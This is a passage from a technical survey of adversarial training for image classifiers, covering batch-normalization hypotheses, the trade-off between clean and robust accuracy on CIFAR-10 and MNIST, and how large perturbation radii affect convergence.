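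In their last test, Zhang and colleagues kept one shared batch normalization layer and added a loss that penalizes the KL divergence between the network's predictions on each clean image and on its attacked version, much as TRADES does. At 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, but was still seven points higher than that of the adversarial branch in the network with separate layers.

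Xie and Yuille had tried a similar idea on ImageNet, using a loss that matches the logits of each clean image and its adversarial counterpart. It raised accuracy under 2,000-step PGD only from 20.9% to 23.0%. Output matching therefore does not always help much, and the large gain on CIFAR-10 may depend on the dataset, the loss or its weight.

### What each hypothesis still explains

The two-task hypothesis accounts well for the success of separate affine parameters, final layers and tokens. It also explains why the clean affine parameters give no robustness whichever images supply the statistics. But its prediction is weak, because almost any pair of separate parameters lets a network behave differently in two modes. Their success therefore doesn't show what the conflict between the tasks consists of. The separate parameters also don't remove the conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' network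 at 8/255, one set of layers has 94.91% clean accuracy and almost no robustness, and the other has 46.19% robust accuracy but only 82.77% clean accuracy.

The output-matching result also shows that the two tasks can share all their weights if training forces a compromise between them. But no network with shared weights in these experiments matched both the clean accuracy of a conventional network and the robustness of an adversarially trained one.

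Batch statistics still seem to have some effect of their own. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with one set of affine parameters and with two. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. For batch normalization, the second set includes separate statistics. (In the transformer's row, Zhang and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels of the clean and adversarial branches; the figure here is for the robust one.)

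| Network and normalization | One set | Two sets (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch | 0.48% | 22.51% |
| ResNet-18, instance | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| ResNet-18, layer | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| ResNet-18, group | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 1.84% | 12.44% |

With one set of parameters, ResNet-18 retained much more robustness with group or layer normalization than with batch normalization. This agrees with the two-domain hypothesis, since neither group nor layer normalization mixes statistics across images. But instance normalization doesn't mix them either, and it failed almost as badly as batch normalization, as did layer normalization in the transformer. Avoiding mixed statistics seems to help in some networks but not to be enough in general.

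The strongest evidence for separate statistics comes from perturbations of size 8/255, where they raised AutoAttack accuracy from 7.03% to about 43% with all learned parameters shared. When the network used its clean statistics, it also had 89.22% clean accuracy. This was 6.45 points higher than the adversarial branch of fully separate batch normalization layers, though robustness was 3.24 points lower. The clean statistics were almost exactly as robust as the adversarial ones, so there was no need to choose between them at test time. The two-task hypothesis doesn't predict these results, because neither task had any learned parameters of its own.

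The two-domain hypothesis doesn't fully explain it either. A larger radius should move the domains further apart and make separate statistics more valuable. Instead, with the adversarial statistics, the gain under AutoAttack fell from 36 points at 8/255 to 10 points at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the greater difficulty of training at 16/255, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

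There can thus be good practical reasons to keep separate statistics, even if the usual explanation is incomplete. In *SOLAR*, for example, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) still cite the mismatch between clean and attacked images as the reason for separate batch normalization. They train one network that users can run at several widths. Also giving each width its own final layer raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.71 points under seven-step PGD. Since clean and attacked images share the final layer at each width, this gain doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses.

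A more direct test would cross the statistics at 8/255 while sharing the affine parameters. In hybrid training, Zhang and colleagues crossed them only in a network with two sets of affine parameters, which could have compensated for any mismatch. Their adversarial-only test trained just one set, but the loss included no clean images, so those parameters never had to work for both kinds of image. If crossed statistics worked just as well with shared parameters, the benefit would come from computing the statistics separately for each kind of image, not from normalizing each kind with its own statistics.

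## How perturbation size changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy

Networks trained against larger perturbations usually have lower clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) trained networks at several perturbation radii and attacked each at the radius used to train it. Its hybrid training used batches of half clean and half adversarial examples. Conventionally trained networks reached 99.31% clean accuracy on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

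| Dataset and radius | Adversarial-only, clean | Adversarial-only, robust | Hybrid, clean | Hybrid, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 99.43% | 95.29% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 99.22% | 90.79% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 99.17% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
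| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 20/255 | 91.77% | 84.70% | 92.04% | 83.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.38% | 68.69% | 88.95% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 320/255 | 75.75% | 39.76% | 81.74% | 34.45% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial-only training under ℓ∞ attacks lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points at a radius of 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255, so the loss grows slightly faster than the radius. On MNIST, clean accuracy does not fall at 0.1 and falls by only 1.9 points at 0.3, which is almost ten times 8/255, so the same radius can affect clean accuracy much more on one dataset than on another.

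Hybrid training recovers some clean accuracy but usually reduces robustness. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4. These measurements predate AutoAttack and may overstate the robustness of hybrid training, since Zhang and colleagues' hybrid network with shared normalization was far more robust to PGD than to AutoAttack.

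### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy can come from the data, and they construct a distribution where they can prove it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The d weak features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

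Let d be 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let η be 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average has about 99.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

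An ℓ∞ attack can shift every weak feature by ε against the label. The accuracy of the averaging classifier is then

Φ((η − ε)√d) = Φ(3 − 55.4ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Accuracy falls to 95% at ε = 0.024, to 50% at ε = η, and to about 0.1% at ε = 2η ≈ 0.108, where the attack has exactly reversed the mean of every weak feature. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so no attack with a radius below 1 can change its sign. The classifier that relies on it keeps 95% accuracy.

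Some other classifier might combine the features better, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for ε ≥ 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves. The proof runs as follows:

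1. Consider the attack that subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features now have exactly the distribution they would have in the opposite class, and the strong feature is unchanged.
2. Let A be the probability that the classifier predicts the opposite label when the strong and weak features point to the same one. Let B be the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they point to different labels. (Both are averages over the two labels.)
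3. On clean data, the weak features always point to the correct label, and the strong feature does so with probability p. The clean error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ.
4. Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. If the strong feature is right, the classifier is correct when it sides with that feature. If the strong feature is wrong too, the classifier is correct only when it contradicts both. Its accuracy is therefore pB + (1 − p)A.
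5. The term pB equals p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)B. Because p is at least one half, (1 − p)A is at most p/(1 − p) times pA. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, and the strongest attack can only lower it further.

The strong and weak features disagree on 5% of clean examples and 95% of attacked ones. A classifier has to follow the weak features to get the clean 5% right, but the same rule gives the wrong answer on the attacked 95%. The proof does not restrict model size or the amount of training data, so increasing either would not remove this conflict.

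The training distribution then determines a model's clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with a standard margin-based loss, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Training on the clean distribution P gives over 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training at the same ε puts no weight on the weak features, and both accuracies equal p.

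Linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s showed a similar pattern. Conventional training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. When conventional training was restricted to the most strongly correlated pixels, adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

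*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples, as the paper defines them. The numbers above give a reason to doubt that these examples are proper. After the attack, a typical input's weak features favour the wrong label by a factor of about e¹⁸, or 66 million, while the strong feature, when it is right, favours the correct label by a factor of 19. Among clean inputs with the same features, the opposite label would therefore be about three million times more probable, but the attacked input keeps its original label.

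### Distances between classes in real images

Yang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 measurements appear above, argue that image datasets don't have this problem. They also measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in three other datasets. The three include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

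| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples. Every distance in the table is more than 2ε, as it was for CIFAR-10.

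When classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is accurate and robust, because an input that moves by at most ε is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated in this way, because its weak features are unbounded and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

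However, one can't tell from a sample whether the underlying distribution is separated. Consider one example drawn from each class of Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, with η = 0.054. At ε = 2η, the two are within 2ε of each other only if they differ by less than 0.217 in all 3,072 weak features. The chance is about 12% for each feature, so in practice it never happens for all of them. Any sample of realistic size would easily pass the separation test. One could build a classifier that is perfect and robust on the sample, but the theorem would still limit its robust accuracy on new examples.

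Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not distributions. They argue that if close pairs from different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in test sets, so high clean and robust accuracy on those sets should be possible. This is correct for a classifier designed using the test labels, but in practice a classifier has to be trained without them.

In their experiments, the difficulty was generalizing to new images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on test images, a gap of 16.33 points, compared with 6.19 points for conventional training. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 93.45% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The same weights therefore worked quite well on both the clean and adversarial versions of the training images.

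Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With the strongest TRADES penalty on CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.65 to 26.49 points. Robust test accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (84.46% to 84.69%). On SVHN with a weaker TRADES penalty, robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 62.41% and clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. Better generalization can evidently improve both accuracies at once, though clean accuracy on SVHN was still below the 96.66% reached by conventional training with dropout.

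### How a small sample creates a trade-off

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy when there are too few training examples, even if nothing about the task or the model requires it. They reason that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people classify images well with or without imperceptible changes, and that large networks are flexible enough to represent complicated functions.

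They show this with linear regression. Let the target be exactly θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, with true weights (1, 0, 1). The training set contains only the point (0, 0, 1), and the learner chooses the smallest weights (in Euclidean length) that fit it. These are (0, 0, 1), so only the weight on x₁ is wrong.

If we now add the correctly labelled point (1, 1, 0), whose target is 1, the smallest weights that fit both points are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by ½. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the mean squared error on clean inputs changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. It rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added point's label has no noise. Adding another point, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all three weights and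 reduce the error to zero.

For any set of extra points, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

reduction in clean error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Σ is the matrix of average products of the features. The vector v is the part of the true weights that the learner can fit only with the extra points, and w is the part it still can't determine. vᵀΣv is never negative, but 2wᵀΣv can be. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the clean error rises by 1.75. The error can't rise if Σ is the identity matrix, because the learner's bias toward small weights then matches how errors in the weights affect predictions. It also can't rise if the data determine every weight.

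An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), illustrates the same effect by fitting a curve to points on a staircase. With few points, a straight line through them predicts well. Requiring the curve to stay flat around each point, as the staircase does, makes it bend away from the staircase elsewhere, which adds error. This extra error shrinks as more points are added.

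On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and conventional training narrowed as they added labelled images. They also studied robust self-training, in which a conventionally trained network labels extra images for adversarial training. They proved that, in noiseless linear regression, the method never increases clean error and makes robust error equal to clean error. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks at 8/255.

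| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial-only | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Conventional, extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images also helped conventional training, so a fair comparison uses the same data for both methods. On the same data, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them.

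Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues seem to show the opposite. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, by acting as data augmentation. As they added data, the benefit disappeared and adversarial training began to lower clean accuracy. Work by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues summarize, suggests how both findings could be right. In a simplified model with a weak attacker, the gap between robust and ordinary training first grows with the sample size, then shrinks, and vanishes with infinite data. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the trade-off persists with any amount of data.

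Large networks can depend heavily on data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a vision transformer with perturbations of 8/255. Trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. These rose to 94.40% and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the training images came from a set of 50 million generated by a diffusion model. Transformers need a lot of data even in conventional training, so not all of the 17-point gain in clean accuracy reflects a smaller loss from adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data is very important for robust generalization.

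### Trade-off curves with unlimited data

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) assumes infinite data to remove the effect of sample size. The attacker can replace the data distribution P with any distribution within a W_2 distance ε of it, but cannot change labels. A model's standard risk is its expected loss on P, and its adversarial risk is its worst expected loss over the distributions the attacker can choose. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the class lowers one risk without raising the other. The Pareto curve plots the two risks of every such model.

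For linear regression with squared loss, the adversarial risk has a closed form:

adversarial risk = (√(standard risk) + ε‖θ‖₂)²

In a linear model with weights θ, moving an input by δ changes the model's error by δ·θ, which is at most ‖δ‖₂‖θ‖₂ in size. The attacker's budget limits the root mean square of ‖δ‖₂ to ε, so the root mean square error can rise by at most ε‖θ‖₂. The attacker reaches this bound by moving each input along θ by a distance proportional to its existing error. The learner therefore has to choose between weights that fit the clean distribution P and smaller weights that limit this increase.

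Both risks are convex in θ, so minimizing λ times the standard risk plus the adversarial risk for each λ ≥ 0 traces almost the whole curve. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true weight vector has length 1, and the target noise has variance 1. The formula then gives the following ends of the curve.

| ε | Lowest standard risk: standard, adversarial | Lowest adversarial risk: standard, adversarial |
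|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00, 1.21 | 1.01, 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 2.25 | 1.33, 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.00, 4.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |

At ε = 0.1, the two ends of the curve almost coincide, so a learner gives up little by choosing either. As the radius grows, the curve lengthens and moves towards higher adversarial risk. At ε = 1, the model with the lowest adversarial risk has all its weights at zero, so it ignores the input. In this example, this happens at every radius from about 0.71 upwards.

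The trade-off persists with infinite data here partly because an attacked example keeps its old target even though its true value has changed. Moving an input by δ changes the true value by δ·θ₀, where θ₀ is the true weight vector. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only perturbations that leave the true value unchanged, and in their setting the trade-off disappears once the data determine the weights.

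For classification, Mehrabi and colleagues assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, centred at μ or −μ, and consider only linear classifiers. If perturbations are measured in ℓ2 distance and the covariance is the identity, there is no trade-off, because the classifier whose weights point along μ minimizes both clean and adversarial risk at every radius ε. If perturbations are measured in ℓ∞ distance, the adversarial risk penalizes ‖θ‖₁ and favours weights concentrated on a few strong features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. A trade-off then appears and widens as ε grows.

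The 0–1 loss, which counts errors, is not convex, but the derivation of the whole classification curve treats it as convex, so the method may miss some Pareto-optimal classifiers. Any classifier it finds with a positive weight on both risks is still Pareto-optimal, and the ℓ2 result doesn't rely on convexity.

Mehrabi and colleagues also studied a two-layer network with random, fixed first-layer weights, using an approximation valid for small ε. Increasing its width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both standard and adversarial risk but didn't shorten the tradeoff curve between them. This is some evidence that the tradeoff isn't simply due to a lack of capacity, though a network with an untrained first layer is a limited stand-in for a deep one.

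### Larger radii and the choice of regularization

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, consider what happens when data are scarce. They let the number of examples and the number of features grow together in a fixed ratio. The inputs are Gaussian with independent features, the labels come from a linear rule with or without noise, and the learner is a linear classifier that trains on attacked inputs with a penalty on its weights. They split the robust error into two parts:

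robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attack can change. When the labels have no noise, the clean error equals the angle between the learned and true weights, divided by π. The boundary error also depends on how far an attack can move the score, measured in standard deviations of the score. For an ℓ∞ attack, this is

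κ = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

In this model, even the true classifier has a boundary error, because there is no gap between the classes. With noiseless labels, its robust error is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within κ of zero, which is 8% for κ = 0.1 and 38% for κ = 0.5.

Changing a classifier's weights can reduce κ even if ε stays the same. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and √d if all d weights are equal in size. With 3,072 features, a given ε can therefore have 55 times as much effect on one classifier as on another. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ favours the less affected classifier, whereas the usual penalty on ‖w‖₂ doesn't distinguish between them. But if the true rule uses many features, a classifier that uses only a few will make more errors on clean data.

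Vilucchio and colleagues find that matching the penalty to the attack in this way can improve both robustness and accuracy significantly more than other penalties do. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as ε grows. They suggest that the same may be true of deep networks, where the architecture, the learning algorithm and the stopping time act as implicit penalties. If so, some of the loss in networks' clean accuracy at large radii may come from design choices that suit conventional training better than adversarial training. Their proofs cover only linear models, so they don't establish how much of the loss comes from these choices.

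### Scaling up, and images that people misread

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far more data and larger models can go at a fixed radius of 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the resulting TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. One of them was

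loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The remaining quantities are fitted constants, with B and E depending on the quality of the images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas were useful within the range of the experiments. They indicated that the previous best network was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, was about 1 percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

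The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because it comes from a long extrapolation. Training the best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. A small error in the fitted exponents could move the ceiling considerably.

To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If they had also classified every other attacked image correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the match may be partly luck, since the figure comes from three people and assumes perfect performance on 7,371 images they didn't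 see.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. For example, one attack changed a picture of a horse so much that raters no longer saw a horse.

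These images are hard to reconcile with the idea that CIFAR-10's classes are far apart. The closest images of different classes in the dataset are nearly seven times 8/255 apart, but a change of 8/255 was enough to make people see something else. This is probably because the dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible images, so a picture that people would assign to another class can lie close to a dataset image without being in the dataset.

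The count of 727 invalid images applies to this network and these attacks. Attacks on robust networks tend to make changes that are meaningful to people, so attacks on a less robust network might produce fewer invalid images. With the 727 images excluded, the best network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. It would still fail on 1,902 valid images, or 19% of the original test set.

Later records are only slightly higher. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. MeanSparse, the entry with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, adds an operation to that network after training, but a stronger attack reduces its accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images, though it isn't in the leaderboard's top three.

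### Sources of the lost accuracy

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a shortage of training data probably accounts for much of the lost clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks do well on both clean and adversarial versions of their training images but much worse on new images. In the comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, half a million extra images removed about two-fifths of the loss in clean accuracy. But data have not removed all of it. Bunzel found that robust models on the leaderboard still had clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than conventional networks with the same architecture.

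Model size matters most when there is enough data to use it. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer had 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes. Their larger one, trained for five times as many passes, was 1.4 points higher in clean accuracy and 3.7 points higher in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that, with good synthetic data, the best way to use extra computation is to increase model size and dataset size at about the same rate. At large perturbation radii, training can also fail to find good weights because of optimization problems rather than limited model capacity.

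About 28% of the best network's failures under AutoAttack occur because the radius is large enough to change what people see in the image. Such a radius may also lower clean accuracy, since Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels, and a network trained on these images learns the wrong labels. These images are unlikely to be the main reason for the 2.6 points of clean accuracy lost at 2/255, where the attacker can change each colour value by only two levels. The theory for weak attackers suggests that more data should remove such a loss, but the large-scale experiments used 8/255, so they don't test this prediction.

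The remaining loss in clean accuracy could come from features that predict the label on P but are weaker than ε. Nobody has measured how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 these features cause, and the answer depends partly on how one defines the correct label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attack of size 2η gives an input the features of the opposite class. If the correct label is the most probable one under P, the attack has changed it, and the radius is too large for the task. If the correct label is the one a person would choose, and people don't notice the weak features, the label hasn't changed. A robust classifier must then ignore features that help on clean data, and no amount of extra data will recover the lost accuracy.

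## How perturbation size affects convergence

Adversarial training at a large perturbation radius can fail in three ways. The optimizer may stall even though good weights exist. The training attack may be too weak, so that the loss falls while the network remains easy to fool. Finally, there may be no robust classifier at that radius. The training loss alone can't always show which has happened.

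### Separable data

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study a linear classifier that learns by gradient descent to tell apart two classes that a hyperplane can separate. Let γ be the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves, meaning its distance to the nearest training example. If the attack has an ℓ2 radius ε below γ, the attacked classes are still separable, and the loss on them falls towards zero as the weights grow. After t steps, this loss is at most of order

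log²t / ( t · (γ − ε)² )

If γ = 1, the factor (γ − ε)^−2 is 1 for clean training, 4 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 0.9. Training at ε = 0.9 therefore needs roughly 100 times as many steps as clean training to guarantee the same loss.

An example with one weight shows where the factor comes from. Put a positive example at 1 and a negative one at −1, so that γ = 1, and let the score be w times the input. The loss is exp(−margin), as in the paper. The attack reduces both margins from w to (1 − ε)w. If gradient descent starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps for a total time t, then

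attacked loss = 1 / (1 + (1 − ε)² t)

w = log(1 + (1 − ε)² t) / (1 − ε)

The factor 1 − ε appears squared because the attack weakens the effect of w on the margin and shrinks the gradient in the same proportion. At t = 1,000 the formulas give these values:

| ε | Weight w | Loss on attacked data | Loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 0.09 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
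| 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.91 | 0.00007 |

A larger perturbation radius slows progress on the adversarial data but, up to a point, speeds up progress on the clean data. The attack removes part of each margin, which keeps the loss and its gradient large, so the weight continues to grow.

When the model has more than one weight, this growth also helps the direction of the weight vector converge. Li and colleagues prove that the part of the vector perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so its angle to that direction shrinks as the vector gets longer. In clean training, the length grows only logarithmically, and the error in direction after T steps falls like 1/log T. In adversarial training with ε close enough to γ, the error falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

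To get this rate, the trainer has to know γ and choose ε to suit the number of steps, with γ − ε shrinking roughly like 1/√T. In the last row of the table, after 1,000 units of time, the weight is smaller at 0.99 than at 0.9 because ε is too close to γ. The faster rate applies only to ℓ2 attacks. For other norms, the proven rate is again logarithmic, and the weights converge to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst attack.

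In a test on handwritten 2s and 9s, small networks reduced their clean training loss faster with adversarial training than with conventional training, though the advantage was smaller in wider networks. The learning rate was only 0.00001, so the result is weak evidence about well-tuned training.

If ε is greater than γ, no linear classifier classifies every attacked training example correctly. The loss then has a single minimum at finite weights. Clean training would reach the same weights with a suitable penalty on their size.

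### When zero weights are the best choice

In the one-weight example with ε above 1, that minimum is at w = 0, where the classifier's output does not depend on its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, 2020) prove a more general result for linear classifiers with K classes. They first note that the set of robust solutions can only shrink as ε grows, because weights that classify correctly everywhere within a large radius also do so within a smaller one.

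They then define T_ε as the set of weights W for which no multiple of W, positive or negative, has a lower adversarial loss than zero weights. Since the loss is convex, gradient descent along the line through such a W leads back towards zero and a constant classifier. Their theorem has two parts:

- T_ε can only expand as ε grows.
- Beyond some radius, T_ε contains all possible weights, so zero weights minimize the adversarial loss.

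The first part follows from comparing the loss with that of zero weights. Zero weights give each class probability 1/K, so the loss is log K under any attack. For any other fixed weights, increasing the radius cannot lower the loss. A direction that is no better than zero weights at a small radius is therefore no better at a larger one.

For the second part, the threshold in the published proof depends on the weights, but a simpler argument gives one radius that works for all weights. If ε is at least the norm of every training input, the attacker can move every input to zero. All the scores are then zero and the loss is log K, so no weights can do better than zero weights.

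The theorem does not cover deep networks, whose loss isn't convex. But their training usually starts with weights near zero, so Liu and colleagues measured how quickly the weights move away from zero. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation radii and recorded the first 2,000 updates. At larger radii, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less, and the robust training error fell more slowly.

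Some networks get stuck permanently because a whole layer of ReLUs outputs zero for every training image. These units pass no gradient back, so the layers before them stop learning and the network's output is constant. Adversarial training favours inactive units because perturbations don't affect them. Liu and colleagues say that this failure usually occurs in narrow networks at large ε. This failure may explain why Mądry and colleagues' small networks predicted one class for every image.

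### Jumps in the gradient

Late in training, large radii cause the opposite problem, gradients that don't die away. When the weights change slightly, the worst point for an image can jump from one side of the allowed region to the other, a distance of up to 2ε. For a loss L that is smooth in both weights and inputs, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradients of the adversarial loss L_ε satisfy

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε · L_θx

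The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how quickly the gradient of L with respect to the weights can change as the weights and the input change, respectively. The last term remains even when θ₁ and θ₂ are almost equal, so the gradient can jump.

In the one-weight example at ε = 1.2, the slope of the adversarial loss is −2.2 just to the left of zero and 0.2 just to the right, a jump of 2ε. The minimum is at this kink, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps crossing zero without settling.

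For a smooth loss, stochastic gradient descent eventually brings the gradient close to zero. When the perturbation size ε is above zero, Liu and colleagues prove only a limit on how often the gradient is large. For k ≥ 2 and enough steps, the probability that the gradient exceeds k·ε·L_θx is below 4/(k² − 2k + 4), which is one third for k = 4 and about 5% for k = 10. Large gradients may therefore persist, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

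Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations make convergence harder. In the last 2,000 updates of ResNet-18, the gradient was almost zero for clean training and larger at larger perturbation radii, where the loss surface around the final weights was also more sharply curved. When they moved the weights slightly in opposite directions along the most curved axis, PGD found very different perturbations for the two resulting networks. The perturbations hardly differed when they moved the weights along a random axis. This supports their view that abrupt changes in the attack make the loss surface rough.

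### Raising the radius during training

If small radii are easier to train at, one remedy is to start with a small radius and increase it. Liu and colleagues tried two schedules, where d is the number of passes through the data so far and D is the length of the warm-up:

linear: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

cosine: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · (1 − cos(πd/D))/2

Radius values below zero are set to zero, and values above the target radius are set to the target. If ε_min is at most zero and ε_max is above the target, the radius starts at zero, rises to the target and then stays there.

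The table compares these schedules with a constant radius. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any one of five attacks.

| Dataset, network and radius | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Constant | 98.44% | 80.42% |
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Cosine | 98.92% | 83.22% |
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | Linear | 98.94% | 82.95% |
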